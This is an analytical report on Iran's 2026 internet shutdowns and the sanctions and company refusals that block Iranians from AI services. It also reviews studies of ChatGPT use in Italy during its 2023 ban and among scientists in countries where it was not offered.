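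How much room an approved list leaves for circumvention depends on what it contains. Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, found that the filter in June 2025 let through DNS and ordinary web traffic and silently dropped every other protocol tested, so a tool that could imitate web traffic might still work. Aceto and colleagues put the fall in international traffic at about 90%, but say that millions of Iranians kept some access with help from circumvention developers. The government approved almost nothing when the January shutdown began.

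Iran relaxed the list after 27 January. Google, Gmail, GitHub, the main app stores and ChatGPT became reachable, while Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still needed a circumvention tool. WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was completely blocked in tests by OONI, a project that measures censorship through volunteers' devices. But more VPNs worked again, and *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that the circumvention tool Psiphon reached over 4 million daily users. OONI's tests classed Psiphon as blocked after the shutdown, so a tool can fail a standard test and still work for many people.

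### What still worked in January 2026

Aceto and colleagues conclude that no circumvention tool relying on ordinary internet connections could work during the January shutdown. Nobody could test the tools from inside the country at the time, so this conclusion rests mainly on the collapse in traffic and on reports from users. Amnezia (2026), a VPN company with more than 300,000 users in Iran, provides further evidence from its own records. It says that active connections to its free service had fallen almost to zero by 10 January, and a company that sells VPNs has little reason to exaggerate such a failure.

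The main alternative was Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which doesn't pass through Iran's cables. Activists had helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into the country since 2022, and in January SpaceX made access free. The government jammed the signal, and some areas lost up to 80% of data packets for part of the time, while others had little or no disruption. A recent law also equates using Starlink with espionage, which can carry the death penalty. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) describes raids on homes to seize equipment. It also gives an estimate of half a million people with access, mostly in northern Tehran, which would be about ten people for each smuggled terminal and roughly one Iranian in 180.

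Some people turned to apps that pass messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth. Noghteha, an Iranian version of one such app, Bitchat, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January, though many probably came before the shutdown took hold on the evening of the 8th. Researchers had found serious security flaws in Bitchat, and nobody had independently audited either app. These apps can carry a message across a neighbourhood if enough people have them, but they can't connect to YouTube or any other service abroad.

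### White SIM cards and Internet Pro

By the second shutdown of 2026, the government had a system of exceptions ready. According to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), favoured individuals had "white SIM cards", mobile lines that the operator exempts from the restrictions, and larger institutions had access at particular physical locations. Card holders included officials, state media figures and allies of the government. In early March a government spokesperson said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

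IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports that the government officially launched a paid tiered-access service named Internet Pro on 14 April, sold through state-backed mobile operators. IPinfo (2026), a company that maps internet addresses, lists the eligible groups as commercial cardholders, registered freelancers, academics and certain industry users. The conditions may have resembled those of an earlier pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, where applicants had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed IP address and sign a pledge not to misuse their access. The pilot therefore tied every approved connection to a named person, which the everyday filter does not do for most VPN users.

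Exceptions to the shutdown had spread by mid-April, according to Madory's *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026). Traffic was still a small fraction of normal, but it was orders of magnitude higher than in the first ten days of the January shutdown. The exceptions weakened the government's claim that it had cut the internet to prevent cyberattacks. As a sociologist at Tehran University complained, military officials and diplomats kept full access even though they were more likely targets than the people who had lost it.

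Approved users could also share or sell their connections. Traffic from this group dropped sharply on 15 March, reportedly during a government crackdown on them. An Iranian computer engineer told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that some VPN sellers had open internet access at government offices or media agencies and secretly ran other people's traffic through it. The engineer said that the largest part of the market belonged to people inside the army and security services. These claims come from one anonymous source, who also helps run a rival network of free VPNs, but they are plausible because permitted connections are scarce under an allowlist and the state decides who gets them.

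### The price of a gigabyte

For Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet*, researchers interviewed 16 adults and 4 teenagers between 14 and 25 April 2026, about halfway through the long shutdown. They chose people with different jobs and backgrounds, so the interviews show how people coped and not how many did what. The prices they reported for VPN access ran from about $0.88 to $17.65 per gigabyte, when the minimum wage was about $0.48 an hour. In working time, one gigabyte cost:

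- at the lowest price, 0.88 / 0.48 ≈ 1.8 hours
- at the highest price, 17.65 / 0.48 ≈ 37 hours

A gigabyte is roughly enough for an hour of standard-definition video. Even the lowest price for one, about 150,000 tomans, was close to what many paying users were spending on VPNs per month in June 2025. The highest monthly bill in the interviews was 14 million tomans, or about $82, equal to 172 hours of minimum-wage work. The connections kept dropping, and sellers offered no guarantee and sometimes cheated their customers.

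Most of those who kept paying needed the internet for their income. They were programmers, traders, freelancers with foreign clients and owners of online shops. Some had an employer abroad who covered the cost. A smaller group shared subscriptions, sometimes bought by relatives overseas. Others paid, gave up in frustration and eventually paid again.

Older people, people on low incomes and those whose work didn't depend on the internet were the most likely to give up. They went back to satellite television, phone calls and text messages, or installed Iranian apps. Interviewees' guesses at the share of people around them who were still connected ranged from 10% to 40%. One trader knew of three people still connected out of about thirty.

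When people gave up their VPNs, this also affected those who could still afford one. One interviewee's brother always had a working connection but used Iranian messaging apps anyway, because the people he needed to reach no longer had one. Before the shutdowns, the same network effect had kept people on Telegram and WhatsApp, since nobody wanted to move to an Iranian app alone. Once a VPN cost several hours' wages per gigabyte, enough people left that the rest had a reason to follow them to Iranian apps.

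The change doesn't seem to have lasted for most users. In ISPA's June survey, less than four weeks after service began to return, about three-quarters of internet users had a VPN or similar tool. Many of those who gave up in April probably couldn't afford to continue, and went back when cheaper tools worked again.

### The partial return

The government argued publicly over whether to reconnect the country. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) follows the dispute day by day. President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee on 12 May, and on 25 May it voted 9 to 2 to restore access to its pre-January level. The next day an administrative court suspended the resolution that had created the committee, but reconnection went ahead. The suspension followed a complaint from four people, including a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace.

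OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports two very different figures for the recovery. NetBlocks put connectivity at around 86% of its earlier level, while Kentik put traffic at around 40%. NetBlocks measures whether devices can connect, and Kentik measures how much data moves. A phone that can reach the network but takes a minute to load a page counts fully towards the connectivity figure but adds little to the traffic figure. For most purposes, the traffic figure is the better guide to what people could do online.

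Kentik's figure rose to about 60% by 29 May. Filterwatch believes the government opened the gateways so that monitors would report a recovery, but deliberately kept capacity low. The head of the state infrastructure company said instead that service needed several days to recover after such a long interruption. Later data make a purely technical explanation less likely. Ohlsen (2026), in *Natural disasters and government interference*, reports that traffic on Cloudflare's network climbed as high as 90% of its pre-shutdown level and then settled at about 59%, close to its February level. The network could evidently carry more traffic than it was carrying. This fits continued restrictions, although business closures may explain some of the missing traffic, and the data don't prove that the government intended to mislead monitors.

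VPNs also became less reliable than before. A source in Iran's communications sector told Habibinia in June that the authorities were updating their blocklists hour by hour, so new workarounds didn't last long. NetBlocks' research director said that every earlier shutdown in Iran had also ended with tighter controls, according to the Miami Herald.

Even so, people signed up for VPNs as soon as they could. In TechRadar's *'Iranians want to reconnect with the outside world'* (2026), the Swiss company Proton says that sign-ups from Iran to its VPN were 6,000% above normal on 27 May and 17,500% above normal a day later. During a brief return of service on 21 January, it had recorded an increase of 400,000%. Proton is reporting on its own product and doesn't say how many sign-ups it normally gets. If the usual number were ten, a 400,000% increase would mean about 40,000. The timing is more informative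 than the size of the increases. Cloudflare's independent data also show traffic returning on 21 January, so people had wanted VPNs during the shutdown but had no way to sign up.

### A site that no VPN could reach

By July 2026 VPNs were working again, at least for people who could find a good one, but they couldn't help anyone reach Football 360, a sports site whose .ir domain the national registry suspended on July 20. No government body took responsibility for the suspension. Neither a VPN nor a different DNS server gets around a suspended domain, because every DNS server relies on the registry for names ending in .ir, so a VPN server in Germany gets the same result as a phone in Tehran.

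Circumvention therefore requires both a working connection and a service that is still available. In January, YouTube would have worked for any Iranian who could reach it, but there was no connection. In July, Iranians could connect, but nothing was available under Football 360's name. Similarly, Iran's allowlist let ChatGPT through in February, but OpenAI did not offer it to people in Iran.

This lesson has limits. Football 360 could presumably return under a .com address, which the government would then have to filter like any other. Iran could block the route abroad only because it controls almost every cable out of the country. No AI company has that control, but one that refuses foreign customers does decide whether its own servers respond to them.

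### What the shutdowns cost

The fact-checking organisation FactNameh, cited by IODA, estimated that the long shutdown cost around $40 million a day, or about $3.5 billion over 87 days if that rate held. Iran's Digital Commerce Council estimated the damage to the digital economy at 120 trillion tomans ($800 million) over the three months of winter, which included about 40 days of shutdown. That works out at roughly $20 million for each day offline. The two estimates are compatible, since FactNameh's covers the whole economy, but both are rough.

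The effect on jobs is harder to separate from the war. Iran's social affairs minister said after 50 days that a million businesses had disappeared and two million people had become unemployed, but he blamed "the war situation" in general. The communications minister acknowledged that around 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. In a national survey that Ghaempanah published in May to defend the reconnection, 47.5% of respondents reported harm to a business or a loss of income, and 36.1% reported disruption to their studies. In the same survey, 8.2% wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, 51.2% wanted the internet of early January back, and 37.7% wanted no restrictions at all.

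These costs help to explain why Iran doesn't run its strictest controls all the time, but tiered access could change that. Madory argues that each exception relieves some of the pressure to end a shutdown, because the businesses and officials with the most influence get their connections back first. Iran's operators kept Internet Pro when service returned in May. The mobile operator Hamrah-e Aval told subscribers they could switch it off and keep their unused data for later.

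## Iranians and foreign AI services: blocked from both sides

Iranians could use YouTube and Instagram if the government stopped filtering them, but ChatGPT is restricted mostly by OpenAI, which does not offer it to people in Iran. The other big American AI companies refuse Iranians too. The Iranian government let ChatGPT through when it relaxed the January shutdown. Its restrictions are less consistent than the companies': it filters some foreign services, slows foreign traffic in general and sometimes cuts it off altogether.

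### Who refuses Iranian users

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* includes all seven of Iran's land neighbours, even Afghanistan, but not Iran. Google also leaves Iran off its list of supported countries for the Gemini API and AI Studio, a tool for developers. It advises people in unlisted countries to try Gemini through Vertex AI, which is part of Google Cloud. But Jafarbeklou, writing from Iran in *The Right to Science Under Siege*, reports that Google Cloud blocks Iranian addresses too.

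Anthropic bars the use of its models in certain regions because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The Iranian news agency Fars reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok have been closed to Iranians since they launched (Gooya News, *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی*, 2026).

The OpenAI and Google lists don't include reasons for omitting a country. Sanctions are the obvious explanation for Iran, but they can't explain every omission, since both lists also leave out China, which is under no comparable American embargo.

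### Telling the two blocks apart

When a page won't load in Tehran, the user may not know whether sanctions or Iran's own restrictions are responsible, but the way it fails often gives a clue. *Breaking the Web*, Payande's article for the Internet Society, describes tests on Adobe, whose full range of services depends on at least 531 domains. At least 60 were unreachable from Iran because of sanctions affecting Amazon's cloud. Iran's own restrictions blocked others, and some were blocked from both sides.

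In one test, a lookup of an Adobe design app's address worked normally outside Iran, but inside Iran it returned 10.10.34.36, a private-network address that no public website can use. This looks much more like the work of Iran's filter than an effect of sanctions, though Payande attributes it to sanctions in the caption. The filter answers queries for blocked sites with the false address of a block page inside the country, while Adobe and Amazon have no reason to send visitors to a private address in Iran.

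Under a provider block, the lookup usually succeeds and the request reaches the company, which rejects it. Jafarbeklou tried several services from ordinary home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Gemini returned the message "Country not supported", and NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, returned a "403 Forbidden" error. Both replies almost certainly came from Google, because Iran's filter can forge a "forbidden" page only on an unencrypted connection. The connection to Docker, a service for distributing software, was refused without explanation, and either Docker or Iran's filter could have caused that.

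Throttling, the deliberate slowing of traffic, produces no error message. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection 2* (2026) attributes the slow service after the May reconnection to throttling rather than to blocking particular sites. It also reports that traffic per device fell to the lowest level on record. Slow connections affect AI services like everything else hosted abroad, although a chatbot's written answer needs far less data than a video.

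The evidence on individual services is uneven:

| Service | Does the company refuse Iran? | Does Iran filter it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Apparently not, as the app worked without a VPN until October 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes | Apparently not in December 2025, since Google's refusal reached the user |
| Claude | Yes, according to Fars | Unclear |
| Grok | Yes, according to Fars | Yes when reached through X, otherwise unclear |

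So the "double block" is not the same for every service. For ChatGPT, the best-documented case, the lasting obstacle is the American one.

### What US sanctions allow

American companies may not supply services to Iran without an exemption. The closest to covering a chatbot is General License D-2, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued in September 2022, during mass protests in Iran. The Treasury said it wanted to help Iranians counter their government's surveillance and censorship. In May 2024, OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved the licence's terms into the permanent rules, but it is still called D-2.

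The exemption has grown since 2010, when it covered only free services for personal communication. A 2013 licence added paid services, and D-2 removed the word "personal". D-2 also loosened the requirement for software, as the law firm Gibson Dunn points out in *United States Expands Sanctions Authorization of Internet-Based Activities in Wake of Protests*. Software previously had to be "necessary" to enable communication over the internet, but now it only has to enable that communication or be "incident to" it.

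The current rule authorises "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". Its examples include chat, email, social media, video conferencing, web browsing, e-learning platforms and automated translation, along with cloud services that support them. AI chatbots are not listed, but OFAC says in its guidance that the examples are not exhaustive, so the rule may still cover them.

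A company that wanted to serve Iran could argue that people use chatbots to translate messages, draft emails and study, and that the rule already allows translation and e-learning tools. But the exemption is tied to the "exchange of communications", and someone who asks a chatbot to fix a program is not communicating with another person. A business that builds a model into its own software through the API is even further from the uses the rule lists. OFAC has also shown that it doesn't want the exemption to supply serious computing power. Alongside the 2024 rule, it limited the power of the laptops and tablets that companies may send to Iran, because someone could connect many of them into a powerful computer. The argument is therefore reasonable for a free chatbot used for translation but much weaker for a frontier model sold through an API.

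Even if its service qualifies, a company may give the Iranian government only free services that are available to the general public. It may not provide a paid service if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer is the government, and it may not serve other people whose property the sanctions block. The "reason to know" test may be harder on a chatbot company than on an email provider, because the chatbot company can process every question a user asks and may struggle to argue that it had no reason to know who was asking.

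### Over-compliance and the companies' reasons

Lawyers call it over-compliance when a company refuses business that sanctions permit. Jafarbeklou argues that over-compliance shuts out Iranian researchers more than the law itself does, and cites a similar finding by Alena Douhan, a UN special rapporteur who studied the effects of sanctions on Iran. In Jafarbeklou's account, companies find it cheaper to block every Iranian address, because distinguishing a student from a sanctioned organisation costs money, a mistake could bring a heavy penalty, and the Iranian market brings in almost nothing.

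This explains the companies' behaviour well, but not all of Jafarbeklou's examples are over-compliance. WordPress is a blogging tool and the rule explicitly covers blogging, so the app store that refused to supply it in the Tehran tests could probably have done so legally. Autodesk makes design and simulation software for engineers, which is hard to describe as communication, so it may be obeying the law when it turns Iranians away. Gemini and ChatGPT fall somewhere between the two, and the text of the rule doesn't settle whether their makers are over-complying.

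According to the law firm Willkie (2022), OFAC encouraged anyone whose service D-2 did not specifically authorise to apply for their own licence, which it would consider case by case. Jafarbeklou would prefer OFAC to write to the big technology companies and promise not to punish them for offering free scientific and development tools to Iranians. Either approach could remove much of the legal doubt, but neither would give the companies a commercial reason to serve Iranians. A clearer rule for AI would also leave the banking problems unresolved. Dehshiri writes that financial sanctions deter even software companies outside the United States from dealing with Iran.

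### The ministry's way round OpenAI's block

For a time, Iran's government itself seems to have bypassed OpenAI's block on users in the country. Around 20 October 2026, people in Iran who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message that their country was not supported. Fars reported that the communications ministry had until then bypassed the block through the network's infrastructure, which let people use the app freely, but that its methods had apparently stopped working.

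Fars doesn't describe the methods, but a report from the Iranian technology site Digiato, *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم* (2026), may offer a clue. It said in June that Azerbaijan had risen to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian traffic was passing through it. If Iran's network sent ChatGPT requests out through Azerbaijan, OpenAI would have seen Azerbaijani addresses and served them. The two reports are consistent, but neither confirms that the ministry was responsible.

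Such a route might also explain an earlier report. In *Access to ChatGPT from Iran without VPN (May 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone in Iran reported using ChatGPT on 3 May 2025 without a VPN or proxy, although an online check still placed their IP address in Iran. Another user guessed that OpenAI had lifted its restrictions, but a network that diverts only ChatGPT traffic would produce the same result, since the address-checking site would still receive the user's ordinary Iranian address. This single anecdote can't show how many people had access or when the ministry started.

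If Fars is right, a government that prohibits unlicensed VPNs was in effect running one for ChatGPT. A national route likely uses a small set of addresses, so OpenAI could cut off everyone using it at once by blocking those addresses. Iranians' own VPNs are harder to block because they use many servers owned by many companies, which OpenAI would have to identify one by one.

Iranian officials also have a motive to draw attention to US restrictions. Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, says that US sanctions cut Iranians off from about 30% of the internet's main sites and services. Fars, which reported the figure, does not explain how it was calculated.

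### How many Iranians use AI services

A representative survey of how many Iranians use foreign AI tools is hard to find, and the available traffic figures are rough. ARKA Telecom's *Armenia ranks 5th in the world in ChatGPT usage per capita* reports that 3.5% of Iran's population uses ChatGPT, or roughly 3 million of about 90 million people, compared with 4.1% in Azerbaijan, 4.3% in Georgia and 4.5% in Turkey. These percentages come from estimates of adoption and market share based on 2025 data from StatCounter, a web traffic analytics company.

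The Iranian figure is probably too low. A VPN makes its user appear to be in another country, so traffic statistics tend to miss the very people who had to get round a block. Azerbaijan, with about 10 million people, shows how large the distortion can be. By ARKA's figures it has about 0.4 million ChatGPT users of its own. If all of Iran's 3.15 million appeared there too, its apparent rate of use would be:

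(0.41 + 3.15) / 10 ≈ 36%

That is almost nine times the original 4.1%, with no increase in the number of Azerbaijanis using ChatGPT. If the ranking Digiato reported was per head, even a third of Iran's users could have moved Azerbaijan far up it. The ranking is good evidence that many Iranians use ChatGPT, but it can't show how many.

OpenAI has found Iranian accounts too, and announced in October 2026 that it had banned some, along with Russian accounts it accused of spreading propaganda against Ukraine, according to the Indian newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026). The Iranian operators evidently had working accounts, though they may have used them from outside Iran.

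Reliable data on how many Iranians use the alternatives are just as scarce. Iran has a domestic AI platform, and Iranians may also use Chinese chatbots or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An open-weight model would have a particular advantage in Iran because it keeps working on a local computer when the country is offline. Evidence on local resellers of foreign AI accounts is also hard to find, but Iran has businesses capable of reselling them, since unofficial app stores already resell access to Apple's system.

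### Where a VPN stops helping

For casual use, one VPN gets around both blocks, because it hides the destination from Iran's filter and the user's location from the AI company. This works only if the VPN's server is in a supported country and the company doesn't recognise it as a VPN.

Most Iranian internet users also have a VPN because they need one for Instagram or Telegram. Payande puts the price of a VPN at $5 to $6 a month, nearly double what many Iranians pay for mobile data, though many use free ones. Someone who already has a VPN can use it to open ChatGPT at no extra cost. In a country without a filter, people shut out by an AI company would have to find a VPN just to reach its service, so they may be less willing to do it than Iran's experience suggests.

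Some Iranians instead get around the foreign company's block with "anti-sanction" DNS services. Jafarbeklou warns that these unverified services can expose users' data and research to surveillance.

Phone checks are harder to get past. Jafarbeklou writes that OpenAI and some Google services don't verify Iranian phone numbers, so an Iranian researcher cannot open an account even with a VPN. Someone with a foreign number could still pass the check, but most Iranians don't have one. Anthropic said in 2025, in *I am outside of Claude.ai's supported locations*, that logging in to Claude required a phone number from a supported location. OpenAI's phone check for API keys matters more to developers than to people who only use ChatGPT.

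Payment is harder still, because most Iranians have no card that OpenAI would accept. Even for services that the US exemption covers, American banks may process a payment only if it neither debits nor credits an Iranian account. If OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Iran, people there could use the free version, but they would still need an account outside the country to pay for a better one.

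## ChatGPT where it was not offered: Italy in 2023 and scientists in restricted countries

There are no good figures for how many Iranians get around OpenAI's block. Researchers have better data on two groups who were without ChatGPT in 2023, when the service was a few months old. Programmers in Italy lost access overnight and regained it four weeks later. Scientists in China, Russia and some other countries had never been offered it, but researchers can look for signs of its use in the papers they kept publishing in English, because editing by ChatGPT leaves traces in the wording.

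### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority traces the case to press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. The order was addressed to OpenAI, not to Italians who used ChatGPT, though it was reported under headlines such as *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy* (Meyer, 2023).

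OpenAI responded by disabling ChatGPT for users in Italy. Business Standard reported that OpenAI also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March. In mid-April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions by the end of the month. On 28 April, Chan (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the company had met them and ChatGPT was available there again. Users could now keep their data out of AI training, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023), and a European task force continued to examine the company.

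OpenAI's 2023 block in Italy was about as weak as a provider block can be. OpenAI had served Italians until the day it withdrew, so existing users already had accounts and had passed any phone check. They mainly had to hide their location, whereas Iranians also have to get past the phone check.

### The fall of 50%

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the block through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub records the time of every public action, so they could follow 8,193 users hour by hour, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy:

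effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (Austria and France after − Austria and France before)

Anything that affected all three countries equally, such as the approach of Easter, cancels out. The method assumes that, without the ban, Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as Austrian and French programmers.

The abstract reports that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Discover Magazine's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* repeated the figure. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) makes clear in a review of earlier research that the figure refers to the chance that a user published a new software release (a finished version that others can download) on a given day, which is a much narrower measure than output. Among users who listed an employer or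 other organisation, this chance averaged 2.4% a day, and in Italy it fell by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly. Users who listed no organisation showed no significant effect on any measure.

The estimate also rests on very few releases. About 54% of the Italian users, or roughly 964 people, listed an organisation. Over two days, a fall of 1.2 points comes to:

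964 × 2 × 0.012 ≈ 23

The 50% figure therefore comes from about 23 fewer user-days with a release. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a fall of about 91%.

The recovery is just as uncertain. Over the next three working days in the data, the chance of a release was an estimated 0.3 points lower, which was not statistically significant. But the interval runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.5, so the chance could still have been down by almost half.

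### Searches for a way round

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that Italians had lost time looking for a way round the block and had then found one. To test this, they used a synthetic control, a statistical model built from other EU countries' figures, to estimate how many people in Italy would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day without ChatGPT, searches were 52.2 points above the estimate, and the difference faded over the next three days.

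The 52.2 points are on Google's index of search interest, which runs from 0 to 100 for each country and period. They don't mean that half of Italians, or of ChatGPT's Italian users, looked for a VPN. Still, the jump is large and its timing fits the ban. It also suggests that many Italians didn't have a VPN ready, whereas about three-quarters of Iranian internet users do. A fall in searches after a few days could mean that people had found a VPN or that they had given up.

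The researchers also looked at Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' servers. The number of Italians who entered Tor through unlisted servers, called bridges, rose by about 10% over the week, while the number who used ordinary entry points hardly changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to make it less likely that ChatGPT would refuse them. The rise is weak evidence that people got back to ChatGPT, because bridges help against a network block and OpenAI's was a provider block. A bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, but OpenAI would still see the server where the traffic left Tor, and Tor publishes the addresses of those servers.

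### Larger samples and conflicting results

Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced their first study with one of 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. It compared the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. This time, Italy's block had no significant overall effect on output. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to do productive work there in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Users with older accounts produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests).

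The researchers argue that less experienced programmers lost more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved with its help. This is possible for the ChatGPT of early 2023, but the evidence is thin. After the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they tested, neither the newer users' extra activity nor the older users' fall in closed issues was significant at the usual 5% level, though the rise in accepted changes still was. But in their placebo test, which sets the start of the block a week early, accepted changes in Italy dipped just before the real block, so some of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

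The new results undermine the first study's account, in which output fell while people looked for a VPN and recovered once they had one. If overall output did not fall, there was no recovery for VPNs to explain. The later paper still counts releases in its main measure of output but no longer reports them separately. It also moves the evidence on searches and Tor to an appendix and calls it tentative.

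A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), conflicts with the other two. The researchers followed 88,022 GitHub users for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended, and matched Italian users with similar ones in France and Portugal. Productivity, which they measured by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% in Italy during the block, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts.

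| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time without ChatGPT covered | First 11 days | First 6 days | All 4 weeks |
| Overall effect | Half the chance of a release for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
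| Newer users | No significant change | About 10% more active for two days | Output down 15.2% |

The results in the last row are hard to reconcile. The studies define newer users differently and compare Italy with different countries, but neither difference obviously explains why one found a rise and another a fall. Bonabi and colleagues' design is better for measuring a lasting effect because it has a longer baseline and covers the whole block. Four days on either side of a sudden change, in the week before Easter, is a short time to judge programmers' work. A modest fall in output is therefore more likely than either no change or a fall of 50%, though none of the three studies is conclusive.

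### Recovery without ChatGPT

Even if output had clearly fallen and recovered, this would not prove that everyone had regained access. GitHub records what programmers publish, not which tools they use, and output can recover for other reasons. A team that put off a release on Monday may publish it on Wednesday. A programmer can go back to search engines and forums, or use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the order did not affect. Average output can also recover when some people have found a VPN and the rest have learned to manage without ChatGPT.

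Workplace bans on VPNs are a particular problem for the VPN explanation. Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge in their later paper that many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, and that they had no daily data on VPN use. Yet the fall and recovery in their first study appeared only among users who listed an organisation. Their employers were the most likely to stop them from using a VPN at work, though some could have used ChatGPT on their own phones.

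Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates don't show a steady recovery either. Compared with the week before the block, output in Italy was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. If people had steadily regained access to ChatGPT, the drop should have shrunk and stayed small. But each estimate has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so the differences between weeks could easily be chance.

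They argue that VPNs made little difference to their results, because the first week alone gives a similar answer to the full four weeks, and few people would have adopted a VPN so soon. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that people adopted them sooner. None of these studies can show how many programmers got round the block at once, but if many did, they all underestimate what losing ChatGPT would have done.

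### ChatGPT's wording in scientists' abstracts

In *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025) took a more direct approach and looked for ChatGPT's wording in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which made the two easier to separate. The classifier correctly labelled 97% of test abstracts from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and 94% from arXiv, which mainly covers computing, physics and mathematics.

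By August 2023 the classifier was flagging about 12.6% of preprints. Some of these were false alarms. In tests it wrongly flagged 2.1% of human-written abstracts in biology and medicine and 3.9% on arXiv, and it missed 3.7% and 7.3% of the polished ones. If 12.6% is the raw share that it flagged, the true share can be estimated by subtracting the false alarms and allowing for the misses:

- with the error rates for biology and medicine: (0.126 − 0.021) / (0.963 − 0.021) ≈ 11%
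- with the error rates for arXiv: (0.126 − 0.039) / (0.928 − 0.039) ≈ 10%

Surprisingly, use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The abstracts of both the preprint and the 2025 journal version give the difference as "7.7% higher", which could mean a relative increase or percentage points, but the other figures show that it must be percentage points. The classifier flagged 11.07% of preprints from countries with access. If the increase were relative, the rate in restricted countries would be only 11.9%, and the overall average could not be 12.6%. An increase of 7.7 points gives a rate of about 18.8%, or 1.7 times the rate elsewhere. The rate for China alone was 22.29%.

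More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and most of the rest came from Russia and Iran. With China excluded, use was still higher in restricted countries than in countries with access. That comparison includes Iranian scientists, but the study gives no separate figure for Iran.

### Did the block reduce use at all?

The study gives strong evidence that OpenAI's restrictions didn't keep ChatGPT out of China. If about a fifth of Chinese preprints contained its wording within nine months of launch, many scientists were getting its help somehow. The evidence that the restrictions didn't reduce use is much weaker, because nobody observed how much scientists in China would have used ChatGPT if OpenAI had offered it to them.

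Language could also explain higher use in countries without access, because Chinese and Russian scientists gain more from a tool that polishes English than British scientists do. China could therefore have had higher use than Britain even if the block had greatly reduced use there. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official or teaching language, such as China and South Korea. The table gives the difference in percentage points between countries without access and countries with it. The first period ends in early February 2023, when Google announced a competing chatbot.

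| Preprints compared | To early February 2023 | To August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine, all countries | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv, all countries | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| All three servers, Asian countries only | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

Among Asian countries, use is still higher where ChatGPT was restricted, which suggests that a need for English editing doesn't explain the whole gap. But these countries differ in other ways that affect demand, including how much scientists' careers depend on publishing in English. If demand was much higher in China than in South Korea, the block could have reduced Chinese use a lot and still left it 2.2 points higher. The comparison makes a large reduction less likely but can't rule one out.

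Classifier error is a less convincing explanation. If the classifier mistook Chinese scientists' English for ChatGPT's, it should have flagged their work more often than other scientists' before ChatGPT existed. On the biology and medicine servers, it flagged 2.35% of those earlier preprints from restricted countries and 2.01% from other countries. On arXiv, the figures were 2.77% and 4.45%, so the error there ran in the opposite direction and could account for most of the −2.1 in the table. This check can't detect differences in how people use ChatGPT. The classifier recognises polished abstracts, so a scientist in California who used ChatGPT every day to write code, but never to edit prose, would count as a non-user.

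Co-authors abroad can't explain the main result either, because the researchers counted a preprint as restricted only if all its authors were in restricted countries. The pattern also held when they classified preprints by the first or last author alone. They couldn't detect help from people who were not authors, such as a former colleague in Germany or a commercial editing service. If such a helper used ChatGPT to edit the abstract, the scientist may never have used it.

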